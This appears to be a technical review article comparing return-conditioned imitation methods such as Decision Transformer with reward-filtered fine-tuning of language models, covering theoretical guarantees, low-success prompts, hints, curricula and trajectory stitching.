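# Do the limits of return-conditioned imitation apply to reward-filtered language model training?

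## Two ways of learning from successful attempts

Reward-filtered fine-tuning is a way to improve a language model using its own outputs. Developers sample many responses from the model, score them, discard the poor ones and train the model to reproduce the rest. Return-conditioned imitation is a closely related method from research on robots and game-playing programs. Researchers train a model on recorded attempts to predict which action came next, given how well the attempt turned out, and then ask it for the actions that go with a very good outcome. Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, but both train the model by ordinary supervised prediction. Researchers have identified several weaknesses in return-conditioned imitation since 2021, and the similarity between the methods raises the question of whether reward-filtered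 fine-tuning shares them.

Suppose a courier has to get from a depot to a customer through an unfamiliar town, and her reward is −1 for every street she walks. Her situation is the corner where she stands, and her actions are the streets that lead off it. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Picking a street at random at every corner is a policy, but a poor one. A trajectory is the full sequence of corners and streets in one attempt, from depot to customer. Its return is the total reward, so a walk of three streets has a return of −3.

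Now suppose the courier has left the job and we have only a notebook recording a few hundred of her walks. Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy from the notebook alone, without trying any new streets. The policy that produced the records is called the behaviour policy. The simplest approach is imitation, or behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the street the courier took at each corner. This reproduces the behaviour policy, including its wandering. To do better than the courier, the learner has to use the returns.

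### Imitation with the return as an input

One option is to give the model the return as an extra input. Schmidhuber proposed this in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019). In *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues trained agents to follow commands to obtain a given amount of reward within a given time. The method is called upside-down because it takes reward as an input and outputs an action, while many reinforcement learning methods predict rewards from actions.

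Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g(\tau))$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$ of trajectory $\tau$, $a_t$ is the action that followed and $g(\tau)$ is the return of the whole trajectory. The sum is small when the model gives high probability to the recorded actions. Long walks are useful here too, since a nine-street walk is a perfectly good example of what people do on the way to a return of −9. At the time of use one fixes a target return and samples actions given that target. The usual choice, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, is the maximum.

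*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known version. The method writes each trajectory as a repeating sequence of the reward still to come, the situation, and the action. It trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the actions in these sequences. To use the trained model, a user supplies a desired return and a starting situation. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from the target, and the model predicts the next action. On three simulated walking and running tasks, each with several datasets, the method averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is an expert's score. Plain imitation averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of imitating, averaged 63.9.

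In the same paper, Chen and colleagues introduced a simpler method, largely to check what their model was doing. Percentile behaviour cloning sorts the data by return and imitates only the top few percent, with no return input. Where data were plentiful, it did as well as Decision Transformer. Across eight datasets, imitating the top 10% averaged 56.7, Decision Transformer 56.1 and imitating everything 39.5. The filter did badly where data were scarce. On the Atari game Breakout, with 1% of the available records, top-10% imitation scored 28.5, compared with 267.5 for Decision Transformer and 138.9 for imitating everything. Chen and colleagues suggest that their model generalises from poor trajectories that the filter discards. This is consistent with the theory of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, whose guarantees for the two methods are nearly identical, except that a filter keeping a fraction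 $\rho$ of $N$ trajectories leaves only $\rho N$ to learn from.

### Filtering a language model's responses

Filtering for language models is top-percent imitation, except that in practice developers can usually produce more data whenever they like. The same terms apply. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or fragment of a word) as the action. The model's next-token probabilities are its policy, a prompt with a complete response is a trajectory, and the reward is typically given once, at the end.

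*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) has an unusually plain example of the procedure, for a model that re-orders lists of recommended items:

1. Sample. For each of 6,000 prompts, a frozen copy of the model writes eight responses.
2. Grade. A program checks that a response finishes its reasoning, returns a valid re-ordered list and puts the known correct item first.
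3. Filter. The program keeps the first response that passes, if there is one.
4. Fine-tune. The model trains for two passes over the survivors with the ordinary next-token loss, just as it would on text from any other source.

Only 1,912 of the prompts, about 32%, yielded a response worth keeping. The remaining two thirds contributed nothing to training.

People use several names loosely for variations on these steps. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the general term for training on responses that meet a pass mark. Best-of-n fine-tuning keeps the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt, so even a prompt with only bad responses yields a training example unless there is also a minimum standard. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) adds such a standard, keeping the best candidate only if its reasoning makes the right answer more likely than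 no reasoning would. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) keeps written-out reasoning that reaches a correct answer, and gives the model a second try, with the answer as a hint, on questions it got wrong. ReST (Reinforced Self-Training, 2023) samples a large batch and fine-tunes on it several times with a rising pass mark before sampling again.

Instead of filtering, developers can use a reward token, a marker in the model's input that stands for the reward of the response following it. They attach the appropriate token to every sampled response, good or bad, train the model on all of them, and supply the high-reward token when they want an answer. This method is the language model counterpart of Decision Transformer, just as filtering is the counterpart of top-percent imitation.

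### Filtering in current practice

Russo lists Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 as models whose training used filtering, and newer systems still use it. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call it a standard method for training agents, which are language models that use software tools over many turns. *GLM-5* (2026) used rejection sampling to build logical reasoning data, and combined it with reinforcement learning to improve coding and agent data. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots, Tencent's developers used filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage wrote four candidate responses per query. The developers filtered these for correct answers, sound reasoning and agreement among the candidates, then retrained from an earlier checkpoint on the roughly one million examples that remained. They ran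 that cycle once. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports two rounds of filtering, which kept 221 of 1,320 attempts in the first round and 291 of a pooled 2,640 in the second.

Graders for agents vary in how much they check. *WebResearcher* (2025) counted a research attempt as successful if its final answer exactly matched the reference. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) required its weather agent to give a correct answer and call the required tool. It kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter text. Of its two models, the one with 4 billion parameters met both requirements in 31.7% of attempts, and the one with 27 billion did so in 55.0%.

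Filtering matters, at least in the one direct comparison here. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on self-generated attempts with and without the filter. Unfiltered data lowered the average benchmark score to 0.205, far below the model's starting score, while filtered data raised it to 0.421. Discarding whole attempts is still wasteful, and some developers now filter out parts of attempts instead. Slinko and colleagues had a second model judge each step of a failed attempt, then kept the bad steps as context but excluded them from the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, this raised the success rate by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for plain filtering. The GLM-5 developers also excluded erroneous segments from the loss.

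Much of what is called rejection sampling trains one model on another's successes. *Marathoner* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 40,820 attempts by Kimi K3 that had passed every unit test. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used reasoning traces from GPT-OSS 120B, filtered with a language model as judge. *MintAct* (2026) trained a single general model on successful attempts from specialists that had been trained by reinforcement learning. In all three, the behaviour policy is the teacher. Some or all of any improvement in the student may come from the teacher's skill, so these results are weak evidence about what filtering does to a model trained on its own samples.

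### The formula behind both methods

Write $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance that the attempt succeeds after that action, with the behaviour policy making all the later choices, and let $V(s)$ be the overall chance of success from $s$. A model that trains only on successes learns how often $a$ occurs among the successful attempts that pass through $s$. By Bayes' rule, that frequency is

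$$\pi_+(a \mid s)=\frac{P(a \text{ and success} \mid s)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}=\pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by the chance of success after taking it, divided by the overall chance of success. Actions with a better-than-average chance of success therefore become more likely, and those with a worse-than-average chance become less likely. Russo calls this operation success conditioning and proves that, when done exactly, it never lowers the success rate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the same expression for return-conditioned imitation, where "success" means that the return equals the target. In top-percent imitation, success means that the return is above the cut-off, and for a filtered language model it means that the output passes the grader.

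In a simple example, a model has only four possible responses to the prompt "A train leaves at 9:40 and the journey takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" One grader is a program that checks for 11:05, and the other is a person in a hurry who approves each response with some probability.

| Response | Old probability | Passes the checker | New probability (checker) | Chance of approval | New probability (person) |
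|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "10:65" | 0.40 | no | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B: "11:05" | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| C: working, ending in 11:15 | 0.20 | no | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| D: working, ending in 11:05 | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |

With the checker, the overall chance of success is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so B moves to 0.30 × 1 / 0.40 = 0.75 and D to 0.25. The failures disappear, but B is still three times as likely as D. With the person, the overall chance is also 0.40 (0.04 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.09). The approval rate rises from 40% to about 58%, but D, the response most likely to be approved, rises only from 0.10 to 0.225.

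The formula gives the same answer when applied token by token. Suppose C and D both begin with "First". That opening has an old probability of 0.30, and the checker passes one third of the responses that begin with it, so its new probability is 0.30 × ⅓ / 0.40 = 0.25. Only D can pass after "First", so D's new probability is also 0.25, as in the table. The two calculations agree because adding a token to a text always produces the old text plus that token. When the environment involves chance, as Russo points out, successful attempts also contain lucky draws from the environment, which a model cannot reproduce by copying the actions.

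All this assumes unlimited samples and a model that fits them perfectly. The formula also depends on the selection rule. Keeping the first response that passes preserves the formula for each prompt, because the first success is a random draw from the successes. Preferring short attempts, as in *Zephyrus-R1*, adds a second criterion besides success, and best-of-n with finely graded scores makes a response's success depend on which other responses were sampled.

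Return-conditioned imitation and reward-filtered fine-tuning share a formula, but not necessarily every weakness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned imitation is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the environment is nearly deterministic, the target return is the right one, and the data contain that return often enough. They also show that it cannot in general combine parts of mediocre trajectories into a good one. Other researchers have shown that it can learn to imitate poor decisions that happened to turn out well. These results concern a fixed behaviour policy, and the one about luck applies only when the environment is random. A developer who filters a language model's responses can sample again from the improved model, and text generation involves no randomness in the environment, although web pages change, software tests sometimes fail at random, and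 human raters disagree. The question is which criticisms of return-conditioned imitation rest on premises that also hold for reward-filtered fine-tuning, first for single responses and then for agents that use tools.

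## When imitating successes finds a good policy, and which conditions text generation meets

A language model writing a single response almost automatically meets two of the three conditions in the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The third condition, that the behaviour policy already succeeds reasonably often, is often not met on hard prompts.

### The guarantee

The conditions are:

- Return coverage: from every starting situation, the behaviour policy achieves the target return with probability at least $\alpha$.
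- Near-determinism: each action in each situation has one standard result (a particular reward and a particular next situation), and the chance of any other result is at most $\varepsilon$. The behaviour policy and the starting situation can still be random.
- Consistent target: after every step, the target falls by exactly the reward just received. A courier who aims for a return of −5 and has walked two streets must now aim for −3.

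Given unlimited data and a perfect fit, the learned policy then satisfies

$$\text{target return}-\text{average return achieved}\;\le\;\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an attempt. The theorem puts each reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so no return can exceed $H$.

In a fully deterministic environment, every sequence of actions has exactly one return, so conditioning on the target removes all the sequences that miss it, and the learned policy hits the target every time. Unexpected results hurt the policy in two ways. First, they can make an attempt fail while the policy is acting. Each of the $H$ steps goes wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and a failed attempt loses at most $H$, so the expected loss is at most $\varepsilon H^2$. Second, some recorded attempts reached the target only by luck, and the learner copies their actions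 too. If real successes are rare, lucky ones make up a larger share of the examples, which is why $\alpha$ appears in the denominator.

In a ten-step task with a maximum return of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2 if the behaviour policy reaches the target in a tenth of its attempts. If it reaches the target once in a hundred attempts, the bound is 10.2, which is more than the maximum return and so guarantees nothing. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the shortfall is zero for any positive $\alpha$, so the learned policy is optimal when the target is the best achievable return.

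For top-percent imitation, the cut-off replaces the target. The bound has the same form, but the consistency condition disappears because there is no running target to update. The bound measures the shortfall from the cut-off, so lowering the cut-off makes the coverage condition easier to satisfy but weakens the guarantee. Brandfonbrener and colleagues word the coverage condition differently in their main text and their appendix, but the proof divides by the chance of beating the cut-off from a given starting situation, so that chance must be large enough.

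Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) later removed the need for a consistent target in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*. At each step, their method aims for the highest remaining return that the data contain from the current situation. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent target. The method still has a coverage condition, because the data must contain those returns.

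Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to continuous rewards, such as the scores from learned reward models. Any exact score on a continuous scale has probability zero, so the original coverage condition fails trivially. Wachi and colleagues use a probability density instead and let rewards vary slightly around their standard values. They show that the gap between target and actual return is then a small bias plus a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories. A filter avoids the zero-probability problem because scores above a cut-off have positive probability.

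### Checking the conditions for a single response

Adding a token to a text has only one possible result. The policy chooses tokens randomly, but the theorem allows a policy any amount of randomness. If the grader is a fixed program, the reward also depends only on the text, so $\varepsilon$ is zero.

A fixed grader that makes mistakes also gives $\varepsilon = 0$, but the guarantee then applies to the grader's marks, not to whether the answers are correct. An inconsistent grader gives a larger $\varepsilon$. The hurried person in the train example approved response C with probability 0.45. The best prediction of her verdict on C is "rejects", which is wrong 45% of the time, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.45 and the bound is useless.

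The target is also consistent. Because no reward arrives before the end, it stays "pass" from the first token to the last.

The remaining condition is coverage. Each prompt is a separate starting situation, so $\alpha$ is the success rate on the hardest prompt in the set, regardless of the average. Strictly speaking, text generation meets this condition too, because language models give every possible token some probability, however small. With unrestricted sampling, every correct response therefore has a positive chance of appearing.

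With a fixed, correct grader, a model that exactly imitated the correct responses would therefore answer every training prompt correctly every time after one round, without value estimates. In the train example, filtering with the checker raised the success rate from 40% to 100%. It would also have raised a 2% rate to 100%, because only correct responses pass the filter.

### Why one round falls short in practice

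In practice, reward filtering uses only a few samples per prompt. A model that answers a prompt correctly 40% of the time produces about three correct responses in eight attempts, out of an enormous number of possible correct texts. Three examples do not determine the probabilities of all the others, so the model has to estimate them by generalising, and some of its estimates will be wrong.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also bound the loss from imperfect fitting. For top-percent imitation it is at most

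$$C\,H^2\sqrt{2L}$$

Here $L$ is the average KL divergence between the ideal and learned action probabilities, which measures how far the learned ones are from the ideal. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the ideal policy visits a situation and how often the training data do. When the return is an input, the bound has an additional factor of $1/\alpha$. In the finite-data version, the error from limited data falls only with the fourth root of the number of trajectories, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data.

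The factor of $H^2$ is probably too pessimistic for a response of several thousand tokens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use for next-token prediction. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the squared distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The length of the trajectory does not appear in the bound. Filtered responses do not quite fit this case, since several different texts may pass the filter for the same prompt, but the result suggests that length alone does not make a response hopeless to imitate.

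A model could score perfectly on the training prompts by memorising one correct response to each, so a perfect score would be little evidence that it can answer other prompts. This risk of memorisation is the main reason to stop training after a few passes over the data. Developers want good answers to prompts outside the training set, but the theorem does not cover starting situations absent from the data, so how well a filtered model generalises to new prompts has to be tested empirically.

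### When successes are exponentially rare

Coverage can be so low that no realistic number of samples contains a success. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in a deterministic environment, where an agent first chooses between two branches. Each correct action earns 1 on the rich branch and 0.5 on the poor branch, so the rich branch is the better choice. The behaviour policy takes the correct action 10% of the time on the rich branch and half the time on the poor one. On either branch, the agent earns nothing more after a wrong action.

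Yet for any score that both branches can produce, most of the recorded attempts come from the poor branch. Earning $k$ points on the rich branch takes $k$ correct actions, which has a probability of roughly $0.1^k$. On the poor branch it takes $2k$ correct actions, but each is much more likely, so the probability is roughly $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. A learner that imitates attempts with a score of 3 will therefore mostly choose the poor branch. Only the rich branch can produce scores above $H/2$, and the behaviour policy achieves those with probability at most $10^{-H/2}$. The learner would need about $10^{H/2}$ attempts to see one, or ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

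Dynamic programming does not have this problem, because it learns the value of each situation from the values of the situations that follow it, and so needs only records of the individual steps. The behaviour policy takes a rewarded action on the rich branch in about one attempt in twenty, so a few hundred attempts would contain plenty of evidence that the action earns 1 and can be repeated.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of a point moving around a plane. They recorded 100 random walks, with a reward of 1 per step inside a goal region and −1 per step in a ring around it. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost none had a positive return. Neither of the two return-conditioned methods they tested learned to earn a positive return from this data. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal,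 though not as well as implicit Q-learning, a form of dynamic programming.

The language model equivalent is a long chain of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct response is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million. The table below shows how this chance depends on the model's accuracy at each step.

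| Chance of getting each step right | Chance that all 20 are right | Chance of any success in 8 samples | Samples for a 90% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 65% | 18 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 9% | 199 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.6% | about 2,900 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0008% | about 2.4 million |

These numbers are only illustrative, because real models can correct their mistakes and most problems can be solved in more than one way. But modest differences in reliability do determine whether a prompt yields several training examples or none.

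Real training sets contain many problems that a model fails to solve even after repeated attempts. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved fewer than half the problems in the mathematics set DAPO-MATH-17K, even with 32 attempts at each. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026) found that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B never solved 147 of 2,000 competition problems in 64 attempts. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model for images and text, reports that about a quarter of roughly 8,000 training examples went unsolved in four attempts. *POPE* also notes that cutting off long responses makes problems look harder than they are, and it allows up to 32,000 tokens when selecting hard problems.

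### What happens on prompts without successes

If every sampled response to a prompt fails, the filter keeps none of them. The success-conditioning formula divides by the overall chance of success, $V(s)$, so estimating the formula from these samples gives $0/0$. The prompt drops out of the training data, and the model can improve on it only by learning something useful from other prompts. Best-of-n without a minimum standard would instead train on an arbitrary wrong answer.

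Policy gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled response according to its reward, have the same difficulty. A popular one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, with a tiny constant added in practice to avoid division by zero. Responses with positive advantages become more likely, and those with negative advantages become less likely. If all the responses fail, $r_i$ equals $\bar r$ for each of them, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect on the update. *LatentRevise* (2026) uses the term "zero-hit" for such prompts. Low coverage is therefore not a weakness peculiar to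 imitation.

Estimating the value of intermediate steps does not help either if the only reward comes at the end and the model never earns it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) demonstrated this in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* with a path-finding puzzle. The model receives a list of connections describing a star with ten arms of ten points each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it with four reinforcement learning methods, two of which assign credit to individual steps by sampling continuations from them and checking how often they succeed. No continuation succeeded, so these two methods had no credit to assign, and all four ended with a success rate of zero. On a star with three arms of three points, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time,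 all four worked. In the two-branch example, dynamic programming succeeded because the environment rewarded each correct action immediately, whereas checking only the final answer gives no information about individual steps until an answer is correct.

Sampling again as the model improves lets it solve some of these prompts. Zhu and Han trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 1,200 steps on the full 2,000 problems and followed the 147 that it had originally failed to solve. The share that it could solve at least once in eight attempts rose from about 2% to about 24% within 400 steps, then levelled off, with more than three quarters still unsolved at the end. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes hard prompts that show no improvement for many steps and then suddenly go from unsolved to solved.

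### More samples for hard prompts

The most direct remedy is to sample more where success is rare. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Knapsack RL* that, at a success rate of 1%, it takes 100 responses on average to get a usable group, and 229 to have a 90% chance of one. Generating that many for every prompt would take a great deal of computation, so they keep the total fixed and move samples away from prompts that the model already solves reliably. Some hard prompts then receive as many as 93 responses instead of the usual eight. The share of samples that contributed to learning rose by 20–40%, and average scores on mathematics tests rose by 2–4 points. Uniform sampling would have needed about twice the computation for a similar gain. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, also report consistent improvements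 over GRPO from allocating a fixed budget by difficulty.

Drawing more samples helps with prompts that are somewhat too hard. Eight samples give a 90% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 25%, and 93 samples do the same when it is about 2.5%. But if the model gets each reasoning step right half the time, every extra step doubles the number of samples required, so going from eight to 93 makes up for only three or four more steps. The allocation rule of Li and colleagues reflects this limit. It assigns the highest value to prompts the model solves a third of the time, and the value falls to zero as the success rate does.

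*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) proposes the opposite strategy of abandoning a prompt as soon as its samples look likely to be all right or all wrong, and spending the rest of the budget on fresh prompts. This produced more groups with mixed results at about 22% lower cost. It is a sensible way to train on prompts the model can nearly solve, but it drops the prompts that are too hard for the model.

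### Hints

A hint raises coverage by letting the model start partway through the solution. In the twenty-step example, revealing the first ten steps improves the odds of success from one in a million to one in 1,024, and revealing the first fifteen to one in 32.

Zhu and Han measured this on their 147 unsolved problems, using solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. With no hint, Qwen3-1.7B solved 2.2% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. It solved 34.0% when given the first quarter of the solution, 53.6% when given half, and 85.4% when given the whole solution. The model therefore failed on some problems even with a complete solution.

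The model must eventually solve problems without hints. Zhu and Han select 128 of the problems and record, for each one, the shortest hint with which the model has succeeded at least half the time. Each new attempt uses a hint of random length between zero and that recorded length, so the maximum hint length falls as the model improves and never rises. After training on only these 128 problems, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 47.3% on nine tests, compared with 36.8% before training and 44.3% after ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems. On 22 hard problems held out from training, it scored 31.8%, compared with 23.9% for ordinary GRPO, though 22 problems is a small test set. The hints also contain a stronger model's reasoning, so part of the gain may be knowledge transferred from that model.

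Qu and colleagues selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row and gave it the opening of a human-written solution as a hint. They used the shortest opening they tried that led to at least one success, and trained the model on an equal mix of problems with and without hints. Reinforcement learning without hints raised the success rate on the hard problems from 0.6% to 13.6%, presumably because the true success rates were low but not zero. With hints, it reached 15.5%. Hints made a larger difference to the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 42.5% with them and 32.9% without.

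Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint helps even when the hint is gone because models often restate and re-examine the opening they are given as a hint, and so practise on situations they could plausibly reach by themselves. To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating any of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints and worse on the same problems without them, as their explanation predicts.

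*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints, and uses it only for prompts where every attempt has failed. The hint writer receives the question, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and training rewards hints that produce successes likely to carry over to the unaided problem. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a model that had failed all of 98 hard problems received, as context, simpler subproblems based on their solutions. It then solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. That experiment involved no training, so it shows only that the model could produce successes to learn from. In the Keye-VL report, adding partial solutions during reinforcement learning raised the average score on a collection of tests slightly, from 79.41 to 80.13.

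### Easier problems

A curriculum of easier problems can supply the missing successes if the easier problems require the same skill. Prakash and Buvanesh solved their ten-armed puzzle by mixing in an equal number of puzzles with five arms of five points each, without changing the training method. Two other kinds of easy puzzle failed. With two-armed puzzles, the model learned to try two arms and then commit to an answer. With arms only two points long, it learned to look up the answer directly instead of learning to search.

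Qu and colleagues had less success with mathematics. Adding 256 easier problems to their 256 hard ones lowered the success rate on the hard ones from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. Training concentrated on problems where the model could already earn rewards. In a smaller test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an unrelated problem slowed it considerably. The two papers are compatible if the effect of adding problems depends on how much the problems have in common. Hints largely prevented the drop, keeping the success rate on the hard problems at 14.0% even with 1,000 easy ones added.

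Nearly all of these results come from policy gradient training. They should be relevant to filtering, because both methods need successful samples, but the one comparison that resembles filtered fine-tuning is discouraging. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same human-written openings, each followed by the model's own successful continuation. This reached 5.1% on the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for reinforcement learning without any hints. Imitating the human-written openings may have done some of the harm, since fine-tuning on complete human solutions reached only 2.0%. Even so, the model had correct solutions to imitate for problems in its own training set, and the result was far below the 100% of the ideal case.

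## Stitching together parts of different attempts

Stitching means building a good trajectory from parts of different trajectories, none of which was good as a whole. Suppose that on one walk in the notebook, the courier goes quickly from the depot to the market square and then gets lost. On another, the courier wanders for half an hour before reaching the same square, then goes straight to the customer. The start of the first walk and the end of the second make a good route. Dynamic programming can find it because it works out the value of the square from every walk that passes through it. Return-conditioned imitation generally cannot, because it labels every step with the return of the whole walk, and both walks were long.

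No method can stitch in this exact sense within a single text response, so imitation shares this weakness with its alternatives. But a model can combine skills it learned from different responses, and in two controlled experiments filtered training did this less well than a policy gradient method.

### A three-state example

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with three situations, $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in a deterministic environment where every attempt lasts two steps. The data contain two kinds of attempt:

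- Attempts that start at $s_0$. Half of them move to $s_2$, where they always take the bad action. The other half take a different first action. All of them have a return of 0.
- Attempts that start at $s_1$, move to $s_2$ and take the good action there, for a return of 1.

The best plan from $s_0$ is to move to $s_2$ and take the good action. No single recorded attempt includes both steps, but each step appears in the data.

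Dynamic programming works backwards. The good action at $s_2$ received a reward of 1, so $s_2$ has a value of 1. Moving from $s_0$ to $s_2$ therefore also has a value of 1, and the policy follows the best plan.

Return-conditioned imitation needs a target return. With a target of 1, it should copy what attempts with a return of 1 did at $s_0$, but no such attempt visited $s_0$, so the formula gives 0/0. With a target of 0, it moves to $s_2$ half the time. It has received no reward by then, so the target is still 0, and every attempt with a return of 0 took the bad action at $s_2$. The policy therefore never receives a reward. Top-percent imitation also has no data for $s_0$, because it keeps only the attempts from $s_1$. Collecting more of the same data would not help either method.

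Raising the target from 0 to 1 on arrival at $s_2$ would produce a success half the time. The method of Liu and colleagues makes this change, since it aims at each step for the highest remaining return in the data. It still cannot choose well at $s_0$, because both actions there have only led to a return of 0. The change does not help a model whose input includes the whole history, because every attempt that reached $s_2$ from $s_0$ then took the bad action.

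*Free from Bellman Completeness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves two general versions of this failure. Both apply to deterministic environments where the data include every action in every situation. The first theorem covers methods whose only inputs are the current situation and the remaining return. For any such method, there is an environment where its policy falls at least 0.5 short of the best return. The proof constructs two environments with different rewards that produce identical training data, so the method must fail in at least one of them. The second theorem covers Decision Transformer with any length of history. It assumes that the model follows a mixture of the policies in the data when given an unfamiliar sequence.

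### Maze experiments

A neural network might avoid this failure by generalising to returns absent from its training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in their moving-point simulation, with a wall added to the plane. Their "stitch-easy" data contain paths that go up from the starting area and paths that go from the left side to the goal. The usual path from the start leads to places where other paths in the data continue to the goal. The "stitch-hard" data add paths that go right from the start, making right the most common direction there.

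On stitch-easy, a return-conditioned method called RvS, which uses only the current situation, did almost as well as dynamic programming. Decision Transformer, which uses the history, failed completely. On stitch-hard, RvS failed too, doing no better than top-percent imitation. Its earlier success had come from following the most common path, which no longer led towards the goal. TD3+BC, one of the two dynamic programming methods, also struggled on stitch-hard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that its penalty for departing from the recorded actions drew it towards the distracting paths, and its training may also have been unstable. Dynamic programming can stitch in principle, but particular implementations may fail to.

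The same researchers found a large gap on AntMaze, a set of tasks where a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes. Dynamic programming clearly outperformed the imitation methods on data from a highly random behaviour policy. The mazes are deterministic, so luck does not explain the gap, but it could come from the data lacking either high returns or the necessary combinations of starting point and goal. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) identifies another problem with the benchmark collection that includes these mazes, which is that many of the supposedly new pairs of starting point and goal appear together in the data. The paper therefore introduces datasets that exclude those pairs, and finds that adding more data does not guarantee stitching.

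### Repairs

Zhou and colleagues fix the problem by generating new attempts. They train one model to predict the result of each action and another to imitate the behaviour policy, then use the two together to simulate trajectories. They keep only trajectories with a higher predicted return than any in the original data, and train a return-conditioned policy on those.

They tested this in a maze where half the recorded paths reached the goal by a long detour, and the other half began the short route but stopped partway. The best recorded return was 71.8. Their method averaged 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer and 54.0 for imitating the top 10%. The four offline methods that rely on value estimates or a learned simulator averaged between 26.4 and 77.9, and all four varied widely between runs.

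Zhou and colleagues also tested three robot-arm tasks in which the data showed each half of the task separately, such as opening a drawer and taking an object out of an open drawer. Their method succeeded in 48%, 51% and 68% of attempts, and Decision Transformer in none. Plain imitation succeeded in 7%, 38% and 61%, so in two of the tasks it joined the halves fairly often when it started from the beginning of the task.

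The three-state example shows how fresh attempts can do this. Suppose equally many recorded attempts start from $s_0$ and $s_1$. Of those that pass through $s_2$, two thirds take the good action there. A model that imitates actions based only on the current state will move from $s_0$ to $s_2$ half the time, then take the good action two thirds of the time. One in three of its new attempts from $s_0$ will therefore succeed in a way that no attempt in the data did. A filter can keep those attempts, and a model trained on them will follow the best plan every time. This does not work if the imitating model also remembers where it started, because it will copy the bad action that followed $s_0$ in the data.

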